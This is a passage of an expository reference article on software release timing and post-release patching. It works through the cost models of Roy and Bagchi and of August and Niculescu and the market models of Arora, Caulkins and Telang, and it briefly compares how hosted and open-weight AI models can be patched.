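# Post-release patching and the economics of shipping software before it is fixed

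## Faults, patches and the choice of when to release

Post-release patching means repairing software after its release. Sellers once had to mail every repair on a disk, but most can now send one to all their customers over the internet for almost nothing. A firm can therefore gain by releasing a product with known or suspected faults and fixing them later. Researchers have been building mathematical models of the best release date since at least 1980. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice, except that they can change some of their products within an hour and cannot recall others at all.

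Suppose a small firm writes a program that fills in tax returns. The program works by the start of January, but testers still find new mistakes every day. If the firm keeps testing until April, its customers will have bought a rival's program or filed on paper. If it sells the program in January, some customers will get a wrong total, and a few will pay a penalty.

*The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) lists what a seller gains by releasing early: a longer time on the market before the product goes out of date, help from users in finding faults, and sometimes the advantage of being first. But users of a less finished product put up with poor performance and security attacks, the seller loses goodwill, and new customers come more slowly. *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age* (Roy and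 Bagchi, 2004) cites an American government estimate that software faults cost the US economy $59.5 billion a year, of which better testing could save $22.2 billion.

### The terms

Engineers distinguish a mistake in a program from the trouble it causes. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the cause of a failure, and it can lie dormant for years. In the tax program, a line of code that mishandles income from two countries is a fault, or in everyday speech a bug. The failure occurs when a customer with such income asks for a total.

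*A unified approach for optimal release, patching and testing time* (Kapur, Singh and Shrivastava, 2018) describes a patch as "a small program to fix the bugs". The term also covers a change that leaves the fault in place but blocks its effects, for instance by refusing the input that triggers it. Release time is when a product first reaches users. Most early models assumed that testing stopped then. Post-release testing is the seller's continued search for faults after release, while users also find and report them. Reach is the share of copies in use that receive a patch. If 10,000 people run the tax program and 6,000 install the fix, its reach is 60 percent.

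### Why testing yields less and less

The simplest model of testing assumes that testers find faults in proportion to the number that remain. If a program holds n(0) faults when testing starts, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which testers find each remaining fault, then the number left after time t is

n(t) = n(0) e^(−λt)

Roy and Bagchi work an example with λ = 0.10 and 1,000 faults at the end of development. If the tax program had those figures, with time counted in weeks, its testers would find 95 faults in the first week. After ten weeks 368 faults would remain, after twenty 135, and after thirty 50. The testers would find only five in the thirtieth week, so at unchanged wages each fault would cost 18 times as much to find as in the first. Each further tenfold reduction in the remaining faults would take another 23 weeks, and the modeled number would never reach zero.

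The formula assumes that all faults are alike, that each one is removed as soon as it is found, and that repairs create no new ones. Roy and Bagchi show how to relax the last assumption. If one fix in five introduces a new fault, the effective λ is 0.08, and 91 faults remain after thirty weeks instead of 50.

The picture is worse if faults are not all alike. Some cause failures every day and others almost never, and testing removes the frequent ones first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, illustrate this with test records from a command and control system. They estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 units after 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, and at 1,054 units after 130 failures and 74,364 units. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the estimate less than fourfold. They also cite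 data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused trouble only once in 5,000 years of running. A test laboratory is very unlikely to encounter a given fault of this kind, but a million copies running day and night would encounter it about 200 times a year.

Brady, Anderson and Ball derive a law for this in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability*. A fault that a random test triggers with probability E survives t tests with probability e^(−Et). After t tests, the faults with E far above 1/t have gone, and those with E far below 1/t remain but seldom cause failures. Faults with E near 1/t cause most of the failures. If the values of E are spread about evenly over the orders of magnitude, which is roughly the pattern in the commercial bug records they cite, the total failure rate is about k/t for some constant k. Under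 this law, doubling the testing from thirty weeks to sixty halves the failure rate, whereas the simple formula predicts a cut by a factor of twenty. A buyer who wants 10,000 hours between failures needs software that has been tested for at least 10,000 hours.

Brady and colleagues observed in their own work as software developers that when a team has tested a program until new faults hardly appear, a new tester often finds important faults quickly, because the team had searched only where it thought to look. Release can have the same effect, since customers are the largest group of newcomers to use a program.

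The rate at which automated testing finds faults also falls and then levels off. Fuzzing feeds a program vast numbers of generated inputs until something breaks. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) covers open-source projects on OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes them continuously. The first session found a fault in almost 36 percent of the projects, the second in 20 percent and the twenty-sixth in 4.9 percent. The share then stayed around 2.19 percent through thousands of sessions.

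Adding computers brings diminishing returns in the search for new faults. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, ran fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the machines found the known faults in half the time, but finding each additional fault within the same 24 hours might require doubling them again. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in computing finds about ten more faults. The result applies to a given fuzzer, though, and a new kind of searcher may find new faults more easily at first, much as a new tester does. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) accepts Adam Chlipala's argument that the scarcity of expert hours had helped protect software, and that automated discovery now removes that protection. He also argues that the same fall in cost lets defenders scan their code before they ship it.

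Studies disagree on whether the stock of faults in a real product shrinks over time. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reviews two older studies of vulnerabilities, the faults that an attacker can exploit. Ozment and Schechter followed the operating system OpenBSD through 7.5 years and 15 releases. Reports of vulnerabilities in its original code became rarer, but the median vulnerability survived for at least 2.6 years. Rescorla found a roughly steady rate of discovery in two web servers and concluded that finding and fixing vulnerabilities may do little for security. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) likewise found that, after an initial burst, fuzzers kept finding faults at a stable rate per changed line of code. New code probably accounts for much of the disagreement, because the decline applies to a fixed body of code and most products on sale keep growing.

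### How delivering a fix became cheap

In the mid-1990s, a seller that had fixed a fault in its software might have to mail the fix to its customers. The Daily WTF's *My Machine Is Full*, an anecdote from a programmer's first job, describes a supplier to insurance brokers that sent every customer between 3 and 15 floppy disks of fixes a month. The customers inserted them one after another, and the supplier took back the used disks. Users of Microsoft's products also ordered disks, or bought a magazine with a CD in it, according to *Minimizing restarts after automatic updating*, a post on the development of Windows 8.

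Downloads eliminated postage, but customers still had to find and install fixes themselves. A patent on an early update service, *Method and system for identifying and obtaining computer software*, describes how people who downloaded programs from bulletin boards, which were computers they dialed into, had no simple, automatic way to learn that a fix existed. Microsoft launched Windows Update as a web service with Windows 98, according to BetaWiki's *Windows Update*, and added automatic updates in Windows Me, according to KidzSearch's *Windows Update*.

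Automatic delivery still needed a reasonably fast connection. eWeek's *Windows Patches and the Dial-Up Problem* said that a large percentage of dial-up users were very likely out of date because patches took too long to download. Microsoft would send them its larger bundles of fixes on CD for about ten dollars, but eWeek's *We Want Our Windows Update CD* noted that the bundles quickly became outdated. Broadband eased the problem. August and Niculescu put its penetration in the United States at 4.4 percent in 2001 and 27.7 percent in 2011. Web browsers such as Chrome and Firefox now update themselves, but BetaNews' *Twenty years of software updates* still calls the end user the "last mile" of every update, because some users dismiss the notices from other programs.

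Customers do not have to install patches for software that runs on the seller's own servers. The seller of a web mail service, for example, changes the program on its own machines, and customers get the fix on their next visit without having to agree to it. If the patch turns out badly, the seller can roll back to the previous version. In the cost models, the low cost of delivering patches this way makes an earlier release date attractive.

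### Hosted models and open weights

AI developers release their products in two forms that lie far apart on this line. These products are mostly general-purpose AI, which the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Such a model consists largely of weights, the numbers that the developer adjusts in training and that determine what the model does with an input. A hosted model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, copy and run them.

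Open weights are in one respect harder to patch than the insurance brokers' software was, because the developer may have no idea who holds a copy. The supplier with the floppy disks knew every customer's address.

| What the developer wants to change | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Trains the model further and swaps in the new version | Publishes a new version, while old copies go on working |
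| The standing instructions that accompany each request | Rewrites them at once | Has no control, since whoever runs the copy writes them |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Adds or tightens them on its own machines | Can publish a filter, which others may leave out |
| Who may use the model | Closes accounts or limits functions | Can set licence terms, but must find those who break them |
| Whether the model is available | Switches it off or performs a rollback | Can take down its own download page, but not the copies elsewhere |

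Most of these measures are safeguards, meaning training, filters or access rules intended to stop a model from doing harm. Anyone who holds open weights can also weaken the developer's built-in safeguards by training the model further. The two forms are less distinct in practice than in the table. A company that runs someone else's open weights as an online service can patch its own copy for all its customers. The developer of a hosted model may keep older versions available because business customers have built products on them, and a fix in the newest version then does not reach everyone.

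### Five conditions for selling first and fixing later

Selling software first and fixing it later does little damage when the five conditions below all hold. Cheap delivery of fixes is only one of them. The list is this reference's own, drawn from the assumptions of the release models and the history of updates.

1. Failures are noticed. Error reporting built into programs does much of this work for ordinary software: August and Niculescu cite a figure of 2.5 million crash reports a day for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. A crash is hard to miss. A wrong but plausible tax total may pass without a complaint, and so may a wrong answer from an AI model.

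2. A sound fix can be made cheaply. Littlewood and Strigini warn that most models simply assume perfect fixes, although a bad one can leave a program far less reliable than before. Only a long run without failures gives good grounds for trusting a repair. The difficulty is greater for an AI model, which seldom has a single faulty line to rewrite.

3. The fix reaches the copies in use. Hosted software comes close to meeting this condition by its design. Software on users' own machines meets it to the extent that people install what the seller sends, and open weights meet it only if their holders choose to replace a copy that still works.

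4. Harm done before the fix is small or can be made good. The tax firm can refund a penalty, but it cannot make a leaked bank record secret again. Harm that remains after the seller has repaired the fault or withdrawn the product is irreversible harm. The number of users matters as well, since the same fault does more damage in a million copies than in a thousand. A patch to an AI model, moreover, changes only what the model does next, and the advice or program code that it has already given out stays with whoever received it.

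5. Whoever picks the release time bears the cost of failures. Roy and Bagchi minimise the seller's expenditure alone. They remark that adding the users' losses would give different dates, and leave that calculation aside as interesting but difficult. Ross Anderson had argued in 2001, as *After Cheap Discovery* recalls, that poor information security owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical shortcomings. If the tax firm's customers pay the penalties themselves, the firm has a reason to sell in January even when its customers, had they known about the faults, would have asked it to wait.

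## Cost models: how cheap updates bring the release date forward

A seller who can send out patches can choose separate dates for releasing the product and ending testing. Most older cost models treated these as one date. Zhengrui Jiang and Sumit Sarkar separated them in a 2003 conference paper. They showed with a numerical example that releasing first and continuing to test can greatly reduce the seller's total cost, but they offered no general solution. Roy and Bagchi provided one the following year, for a broader model in which testing may also begin before the programmers have finished.

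### What the seller pays

Time in the model runs from the start of development. The programmers finish at time Q, the product goes on sale at R, and the testers stop at S. In the simplest version, the testers start work at Q and find faults at the rate λ per remaining fault, as in the simple testing formula. From R onwards, users also find faults, at a rate ρ (rho), so the number remaining, n(t), shrinks at the combined rate λ + ρ. Roy and Bagchi expect ρ to be smaller than λ because users will probably search less efficiently than testers.

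Leaving aside the cost of development, which the model takes as given, the seller pays

C = v(S − Q) + w × ρ/(λ + ρ) × [n(R) − n(S)] + w × n(S) + g(R)

The first term is the cost of testing, at v per unit of time. This rate includes wages, machines and fixing the bugs the testers find.

The second term covers the faults that users find while the testers are still testing. Between release and the end of testing, testers and users together find n(R) − n(S) faults, and users find a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of them first. Each fault that users find first costs the seller w, which includes the repair, the patch, and the loss of reputation and customers.

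The third term adds the same cost w for every fault that remains when testing stops, because the model assumes that users will eventually find them all. The last term, g(R), is the cost of releasing late, mainly lost sales. It grows with R, and each week of delay costs more than the last. Delivering patches costs nothing in this model.

### Two rules for the two dates

Suppose the testers could stay for one more week. The week costs v. In it they would find about λ × n(S) faults, each of which would otherwise cost the seller w in the field. The extra week pays for itself as long as λ × n(S) × w is more than v, so the seller should stop testing when the number of remaining faults has fallen to

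n(S) = v/(λw)

This number does not depend on how many faults the programmers left in the software, or on the release date. A seller whose software starts with more faults has to test for longer, but stops at the same number.

A similar comparison gives the release date. If the seller holds the product back for another week, the testers remove about λ × n(R) faults before any user can meet them. Only part of this is a gain, because after release the testers would have reached most of those faults first anyway. Users would have found only the share ρ/(λ + ρ). The delay also means that the testers finish later, by the fraction ρ/(λ + ρ) of a week. When the seller subtracts those extra wages from the saving and sets the result equal to g′(R), the lateness cost of one more week, the rule for the best release date is

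g′(R) = w × λρ/(λ + ρ) × [n(R) − n(S)]

Delay always costs something, so the left side is positive. The right side is positive only if more faults remain at release than at the end of testing. R must therefore come before S, which means a seller who wants the lowest cost always releases before testing ends. Roy and Bagchi prove both rules without assuming any particular pattern in how faults build up during development.

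### A worked example

Roy and Bagchi take most of the figures in their example from Jiang and Sarkar, and give no units. The times and costs are easiest to read as weeks and thousands of dollars. The programmers finish in week 5 and leave 1,000 faults. Testers find faults at the rate λ = 0.10 and users at ρ = 0.04. The test team costs 50 a week, and each fault that users find costs 20. Lateness costs 7 times the square of the number of weeks between the end of development and release, so a four-week delay costs 112 and an eight-week delay costs 448.

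A seller without patches chooses only a release date, and every fault left on that date costs 20. In week 10, about 607 faults remain. Testing then saves about 1,213 a week, while wages and lateness together cost 120 a week, so the seller waits. The seller releases at week 23.62, when the two rates are equal at about 311 a week.

With patches, the testers stop when 50/(0.10 × 20) = 25 faults remain, and the release date moves forward to 16.68. Delaying release for another week of testing would remove about 31 faults, but users would have found only 9 of them, so the delay would save 178. It would also add 14 to wages, leaving a net gain of about 163, which equals the cost of releasing a week later. Without patches, waiting that week would have saved the seller 622. Patches bring the release date forward because they reduce the value of finding a fault before release.

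| | Without patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 23.62 | 16.68 |
| End of testing | 23.62 | 34.69 |
| Faults at release | 155 | 311 |
| Faults left for users to meet | 155 | 107 |
| Cost of testing | 931 | 1,484 |
| Cost of faults in the field | 3,107 | 2,135 |
| Cost of lateness | 2,427 | 954 |
| Total cost | 6,465 | 4,573 |

The patched product ships with twice as many faults, but its users encounter about a third fewer. Testers find 204 of the 286 faults discovered between release and the end of testing, and users find the other 82. Users later encounter the remaining 25, for a total of 107. At time 23.62, when the seller without patches would release a product with 155 faults, the patched product has been on sale for seven weeks and has about 118 faults left.

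The seller saves 1,892, or 29 percent, mostly because the cost of lateness falls by 1,473. The cost of faults in the field also falls, by 972, while additional testing costs 553. Releasing at 16.68 saves money only if testing continues for the eighteen weeks that follow. If testing stopped on the day of release, all 311 faults would cost 20 each.

Roy and Bagchi repeat the calculation with other values of w, the cost of a fault in the field. When w is 15, the best release date is week 21.67 without patches and week 15.11 with them, and testing continues until week 32.18. The total cost without patches is 5,611. They print 3,911 as the cost with patches, but their formula gives about 3,991, so the printed figure is probably a misprint. When w is 25, the best release date is week 25.18 without patches and week 17.95 with them, and testing continues until week 36.64. The total cost is 7,183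 without patches and 5,070 with them. In both cases, as in the earlier one, patches bring the release forward by about seven weeks and save about 29 percent.

The dates change a little if the testers start at week 2.5, while the programmers are still writing. Only about 832 faults then remain in week 5, so the seller can release at week 15.67 and stop testing at week 33.08, for a total of 4,318.

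The other variation adds a separate cost β for each fault that the testers repair. Both rules stay the same except that w − β replaces w. If a repair in the laboratory costs 5 and a fault in the field costs 20, the seller picks the same dates as it would with w at 15 and no separate repair cost. The dates depend only on the difference between the two costs, so if both rose by the same amount, the seller would pay more but keep the same schedule.

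### When patches reach only some of the copies

Every copy in Roy and Bagchi's model receives every patch. The following calculation, which is this reference's own, drops that assumption. Let a be the reach of the patches. On the copies that receive them, the cost of faults is the same as before. The remaining copies stay as they were on the day of release, and their users go on to meet all n(R) faults. If the cost w is spread evenly over the copies, the two terms for faults in the field become

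w × {a × [ρ/(λ + ρ) × (n(R) − n(S)) + n(S)] + (1 − a) × n(R)}

With a = 1 this is Roy and Bagchi's case with patches, and with a = 0 it is their case without. In between, a fault that the testers find after release saves the seller only the share a of w. The testers should therefore stop earlier, when v/(aλw) faults remain. The rule for the release date becomes

g′(R) = a × w × λρ/(λ + ρ) × [n(R) − n(S)] + (1 − a) × w × λ × n(R)

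The second part of the right side is the saving on copies that no patch will reach. Every fault removed before release is worth the full w there. The figures of the worked example then give these results:

| Reach | Release | End of testing | Faults at release | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.68 | 34.69 | 311 | 4,573 |
| 90% | 17.95 | 34.30 | 274 | 4,952 |
| 75% | 19.51 | 33.44 | 234 | 5,429 |
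| 50% | 21.54 | 31.12 | 191 | 6,038 |
| 25% | 23.13 | 26.63 | 163 | 6,420 |
| 16% or less | 23.62 | 23.62 | 155 | 6,465 |

The benefit of patching falls faster than the share of copies that receive patches. When half the copies receive them, the best release date moves later, to about 21.5, and the cost rises to about 6,040. The seller then saves less than a quarter of the 1,892 it would save if patches reached every copy. When they reach 16 percent of copies or fewer, testing after release does not pay, and the seller should act as if patches did not exist.

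A seller that overestimates how many copies will be patched can end up with higher costs than one that never patches. If a firm expects every copy to receive its patches, it releases at 16.68 and tests until 34.69. If only half the copies install any patches, its total cost is about 6,617, compared with 6,465 for the seller without patches. With these figures, releasing early costs less than the old policy only if more than 54 percent of copies are patched. The model does not predict the share of copies that install patches in practice, so it has to be measured.

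Hosted products come close to the top row of the table, whereas a developer that publishes open weights cannot tell in advance which row applies. *Patching the Cloud*, which models ordinary software, likewise finds that a seller of hosted software should release earlier, and with more faults, than a seller whose customers install the program themselves. But it also finds that the hosted seller should patch a smaller proportion of its faults. The calculation above gives the opposite result, because a higher reach makes longer testing after release worthwhile.

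### Uncertain markets and shrinking test teams

Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob (2012), in *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems*, study software that a developer builds to order for a large organisation. As in the worked example, they find that a developer that continues testing after release has a lower expected cost and releases sooner. Its product contains more undetected faults on the day of release but fails less often in the field. These results hold even when the developer does not know in advance how much lateness will cost.

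They also let the size of the test team change before testing ends, and conclude that a developer who will reduce the team after release should release earlier. This is surprising, since one might expect the developer to use the full team for as long as it has it. But if the worked example is changed so that half the testers leave on the day of release, halving both v and λ, the best release date moves later, from 16.68 to about 19.0. (This figure is also this reference's own.) The direction of the effect must therefore depend on how a model describes the reduction, so basing a release date on either version alone would be unwise.

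### Users as testers

In August and Niculescu's model, the seller's own testers stop work at release, and users do all the testing after that. The rate of discovery then depends on the number of users, the share who agree to send error reports, and the rate at which each of those users finds faults. A product with few customers therefore improves slowly. People buy faster when many others already use the product, and more slowly when it has many faults for its size. If the faults are too dense, nobody buys it, which limits how early the seller can release.

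There is some evidence that users do this work well, though it rests on Microsoft's own figures. August and Niculescu quote a 2002 memo to customers from Steve Ballmer, then head of the company. He wrote that error reporting had enabled Microsoft to address 29 percent of the errors involving Windows XP and the programs running on it in the first large bundle of fixes, and to eliminate more than half of all Office XP errors with the second.

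The seller in this model earns the price of the product times the number of buyers. Its costs are testing before release, sorting through error reports, repairing faults, and lost goodwill, which accumulates at a rate proportional to the number of users times the number of faults still in the product. A fault found in the first weeks, when few people have the program, therefore costs less than the same fault found a year later, whereas in Roy and Bagchi's model it costs w in either case.

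August and Niculescu find that when more users report faults, a seller should release earlier if the loss of goodwill is large compared with the cost of handling the reports, because reports lead to quick repairs that protect its reputation. But user reports cost more to handle than testers' reports. They may lack details, someone has to reproduce the error, and many describe faults the seller already knows about. One study they cite found that it can take over 20 minutes to recognise a duplicate. If handling is expensive, goodwill losses are small, and users as a group find faults slowly compared with the seller's own testers, more reporting can make it better to delay. The seller then saves money by finding more of the faults itself and selling a more finished product.

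Three numerical examples illustrate this. In the first, the coefficient for goodwill losses is 1.8, a user's report costs 1.2 to process, and a report from the seller's own testers costs 0.01. The best release date gets later as a larger share of users sends reports. It gets earlier instead in the second example, where the potential market is doubled so that more users are searching, and in the third, where a user's report costs only 0.05. The effect is small in all three, with the best date staying between 0.94 and 0.99 for a product whose life ends at 1.5.

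Roy and Bagchi's model contains a similar effect. If ρ doubles from 0.04 to 0.08 in the worked example, so that users find faults twice as fast, the best release date moves back to about 19.0 and the total cost rises to about 5,180. Users reach more of the faults before the testers do, and each one costs the seller 20. But this calculation leaves out the main benefit of early reports, which is that a fault one user reports today will not cause failures for thousands of others next month. The model omits this because it counts the seller's cost only once per fault, however many failures the fault causes.

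In August and Niculescu's model, the best release date also depends on the firm and the product. They cite figures for five levels of discipline in software development, from 7.5 faults per thousand lines of code at the lowest level to 1.05 at the highest. A firm at a high level should often release as soon as customers are willing to buy, and so should a firm whose product will soon be out of date. A less disciplined firm with a long-lived product should usually wait. They say Apple's iOS 5, which came out with flaws that quickly drained phone batteries, fits their results because Apple had disciplined processes and many users ready to complain, though one example chosen after the event is weak support for the model.

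Adding functions can also bring the release date forward, even though it adds faults. In one of their examples, a disciplined firm increases the size of its product from 2.5 to 4 units of code, and the best release date moves from 0.60 to 0.40. Users of the larger product find more faults, and their reports are cheap to process. The reverse can happen at a firm with poor processes and expensive reports, where a larger product that attracts many more reports should come out later.

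Beta testing, in which a limited group of customers tries the product before general release, gives the firm user reports and avoids most of the loss of goodwill, but it does not always bring the release date forward. August and Niculescu find that a disciplined firm that can process reports cheaply should tend to release later as the beta group grows, because each extra week of testing improves the product. If reports are expensive to process, the firm should release earlier.

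### What the early date depends on

All these models treat patches as free to deliver, and most treat repair as immediate. August and Niculescu instead assume that the seller repairs reported faults at a limited rate. They find that if this rate is too low, the seller has reason to delay release, because users would otherwise report faults faster than the firm could remove them. Roy and Bagchi note that a repair probably costs more once the firm has disbanded the test team, so w should be higher after S than before it. They keep w constant because they do not know how it would vary.

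Kumar, Panwar and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Decisions on Software Release and Post-Release Testing*, relax the usual assumption that every repair works. In their model, a repair removes the fault only with a certain probability and may introduce new ones. They also let the rate at which testers find faults change at release, because the product then runs in a different environment. They judge each policy by a combination of cost and reliability, and in an example based on historical fault data, releasing first and continuing to test still does better than stopping testing at release. They keep the assumptions that patches cost almost nothing and that users report every failure immediately.

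If one repair in five in the worked example introduces a new fault, both before and after release, the best release date moves only from 16.68 to about 18.2, but the total cost rises by nearly a third, from 4,573 to about 5,990, by this reference's calculation. The calculation assumes that a new fault is no worse than the old one, and an update that disables the product would cost far more.

The assumption that every fault costs the same matters most where harm is severe. Suppose that one of the 1,000 faults in the example would cost 100,000 instead of 20 because it leaks all the customers' bank records. The average cost of a fault rises to about 120, and setting w to this average moves the best release date from 16.68 to about 28.2. Even this date is probably too early if the disastrous fault is rarely triggered, because testing finds such faults last. In a preliminary numerical study by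 August and Niculescu, the seller delayed release as the proportion of severe faults rose.

The models do not treat irreversible harm separately. In them, every loss is money that the seller pays when a user finds the fault, and the fault does no damage after that. A larger w can represent a lasting loss, such as the leak of the bank records, if someone can put a price on it.

Even then, the release date moves only if the firm bears the 100,000 loss. If customers bear it and the firm loses no business, w stays at 20 and the firm still releases at 16.68. *Sell First, Fix Later* compares the best release date for the seller with the best date for the public.

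## Market models: the seller's best date, the public's best date and who pays

Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang published *Sell First, Fix Later* in 2006, three years after a working paper with the same title. The seller in their model decides how early to release a buggy product and how much to invest in fixing it later. The model differs from Roy and Bagchi's in the role it gives to market size. Writing a patch costs the seller about the same however many customers install it, so a seller with more customers has more reason to release early, with more bugs, and repair afterwards. The paper concludes from this that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society.

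### A patch costs the same for ten customers or a million

A model made for this reference, much simpler than the paper's, can reproduce these results and show which assumptions they depend on. The tax firm's program has 1,000 faults when the programmers finish, and testers remove them at a rate of 0.10 a week, as before. The program is useful until week 100, when new tax rules replace the old ones. Each customer gains $1 for every week of use and, if the firm sends no patches, loses 5 cents in total for every fault in the program at release. The model leaves out testers' wages, so the only drawback of more testing is delay.

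After release the firm can spend a sum k on repairs. Spending $50,000 halves the customers' losses, and $150,000 cuts them to a quarter. In general the share that remains is r = 50,000/(50,000 + k). If the firm has N identical customers, it can charge each of them exactly what the program is worth, and its profit is

profit = N × [(100 − t) − 0.05 × r × b(t)] − k

where t is the week of release and b(t) is the number of faults left in that week. Another week of testing costs each customer $1 of use and removes a tenth of the remaining losses. The firm should therefore release when those losses have fallen to $10 per customer, which happens at b = 200/r. The more it intends to repair, the more faults it can ship.

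Customers' total remaining losses are then always $10 × N. An extra dollar spent on repairs reduces them by the fraction 1/(50,000 + k), so spending pays until 50,000 + k equals 10N.

| Customers | Spent on repairs | Losses left after repairs | Faults at release | Release week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $0 | all | 200 | 16.1 |
| 10,000 | $50,000 | a half | 400 | 9.2 |
| 15,000 | $100,000 | a third | 600 | 5.1 |
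| 20,000 | $150,000 | a quarter | 800 | 2.2 |

Customers in the largest market get a program with four times as many faults as customers in the smallest, but they get it fourteen weeks sooner and lose no more to failures. A firm with at least 25,000 customers would release on the day the programmers finish.

A carmaker facing the same choice needs a mechanic to repair each car, so its repairs cost N × c instead of k. Every term in the profit then contains N, so the number of cars does not affect the best choice. If spending $5 a car halves the owner's losses, the carmaker spends that amount and releases in week 9.2 with 400 faults, whether it sells 10,000 cars or a million. Arora, Caulkins and Telang draw the same contrast with physical goods, finding that market size does not affect their quality. They also find that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases with more bugs than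 a maker of physical goods and invests more in support afterwards. In the small model this holds for any software firm with more than 10,000 customers, the number at which the two kinds of repair cost the same per copy.

### Why a monopolist waits longer than the public would like

When customers are identical, the monopolist's choice is also the best one for the public. The firm collects the whole value of the program, so whatever raises that value also raises its profit. The two choices are no longer the same when customers differ and the firm must charge everyone the same price.

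Suppose a program has 40,000 possible customers. The keenest gains $1 a week from it and loses 5 cents per fault, and the others range evenly down to people who gain and lose nothing. If the keenest customer values the program at $81, the firm earns the most by charging about $40, and half the possible customers buy it. The firm's revenue is 10,000 times the keenest customer's valuation, so it chooses the same release date and repairs as a firm with 10,000 customers identical to the keenest. It releases in week 9.2 with 400 faults.

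An extra copy costs nothing to make, so the public does best when all 40,000 people have one. The total value is then 20,000 times the keenest customer's valuation. The social optimum is therefore the row for 20,000 customers, with $150,000 spent on repairs and release in week 2.2 with 800 faults. A monopolist sells to fewer people and collects only part of what its buyers gain, so it has less reason to pay for repairs, and without them it does better to ship with fewer faults.

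With these figures, nearly all of the loss to society comes from the monopolist's price, which keeps out half the possible customers, and very little comes from its release date. The monopolist's choices leave society about $1.16 million better off. If the firm kept its pricing but chose the best date and repairs for everyone affected, it would release in week 5.1 and the gain would rise to $1.17 million. If everyone could have the program, the gain would be $1.61 million.

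Economists often expect a monopolist to skimp on quality, and another model of the software market finds just that. Kim (2007), in *Essays on Software Market*, studies a monopolist that decides how secure to make its product before the launch. The model has no release date and no patches. If V is what a perfectly secure program is worth to the keenest customer, K(q) the expected loss at security level q, and C(q) the cost of reaching that level, the seller's profit at its best price is

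(V − K(q))/4 − C(q)

The quarter arises as it did above, because half the customers buy at a price equal to half the highest valuation. A planner who gave everyone a copy would count half of V − K(q) instead of a quarter, and so would spend more on security. Kim concludes that a monopolist provides too little security.

The two results are consistent because in both models the monopolist spends too little on the work that has a fixed cost. In Kim's model that work is security before launch, so the product comes out worse than it should be. In Arora, Caulkins and Telang's model it is repair after launch, and the seller makes up for thin support by testing longer. Which model describes a real firm better depends on whether improving quality at launch mainly requires more money or more time.

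The 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* adds a second firm. The firm whose product customers value more always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at release but still gives customers greater value, because they can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patching. Spending on patches and early entry reinforce each other, as they do in the small model, where a lower r allows more faults at release. Competition thus leads to earlier release, which the monopoly result supports, but whether release becomes too early depends on who bears the harm.

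### When failures hurt people who are not customers

In the models so far, every loss falls on buyers who took the program's faults into account when deciding what to pay, so a careless seller loses revenue. The monopoly result depends mostly on this link between harm and price, which fails in two common situations.

Failures may hurt outsiders. Criminals can take over a computer through a fault and use it to send fraudulent mail to strangers, who cannot punish the seller by refusing to buy. If each fault in the tax program costs outsiders 5 cents per copy in use, in addition to the customers' average loss of 2.5 cents, the total harm per fault triples. The number of faults allowed at release under the public's best plan then falls from 800 to 267, and the public's best date moves from week 2.2 to week 13.2. The monopolist still releases in week 9.2 because its customers do not pay for the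 strangers' losses.

In this example, the monopolist releases later than is best for the public if outsiders lose less in total than customers do, and too soon if outsiders lose more. An AI model that helps someone write convincing fraudulent letters mostly harms people who have no contract with its developer. The finding that monopolists are too cautious is therefore no reassurance about failures of that kind.

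Customers may also overlook some of the losses that faults cause them. If they notice only half, the price reflects only half, and the monopolist releases the software in week 2.2 with 800 faults. A planner would choose the same date, but the firm still spends only $50,000 on repairs instead of $150,000, so customers lose twice as much as in the social optimum. If they notice only a quarter of their losses, the firm releases the software on the day the programmers finish.

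Large markets have a further drawback when the faults are security faults, because hackers gain more from breaking into software that many people use. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) build their model around this "negative network effect" and compare what sellers choose to invest in security with what would be best for society. The effect weakens the case for early release in large markets. If the loss per fault in the small model doubles whenever the number of copies doubles, the two effects of size cancel, and the firm ships 400 faults whether it has 10,000 customers or 100,000. It still spends more on repairs as it grows, but the extra repairs only offset the greater threat from attackers.

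### When the seller runs the software itself

A company that hosts its product takes over costs that its customers would otherwise carry. When the program crashes, the seller's staff restart it, restore the data and answer the complaints. *Patching the Cloud*, by Vidyanand Choudhary and Zhe Zhang (published online in 2015), includes this larger share of the costs in its model. The hosting seller still does best with the earlier release and lighter patching described in the previous section, although one would expect the added costs to make it test longer and fix more. The hosting seller also earns more than a seller whose customers run the program on their own machines.

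Choudhary and Zhang find that hosted software has more defects after patching than installed software, yet may have fewer than the socially efficient number. In an invented example, a seller of installed software might ship 200 defects and fix 70 percent, leaving 60, while a hosted seller might ship 300 and fix 60 percent, leaving 120. If the socially efficient number were 150, both sellers would be fixing more than the public would want, and the hosted seller would be closer to that number.

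The word "efficient" can be misleading here. Fixing a trivial defect takes programmers' time that could go into something customers value more, so a good product still has some defects. The conclusion has little bearing on defects with serious effects, and "may be lower" means that the opposite is also possible.

The developer of a hosted AI model bears the costs of outages, wasted computing and support calls. A customer who acts on the model's bad advice bears the loss, unless a contract or a court shifts it to the developer. An AI developer can therefore resemble the hosted seller in its freedom to change the product at any time, and the seller of installed software in how little of the damage it pays for.

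### Making the seller pay

If a seller releases too early because others bear the losses, a court or legislature can make the seller bear them. The economic models support this remedy less firmly than one might expect.

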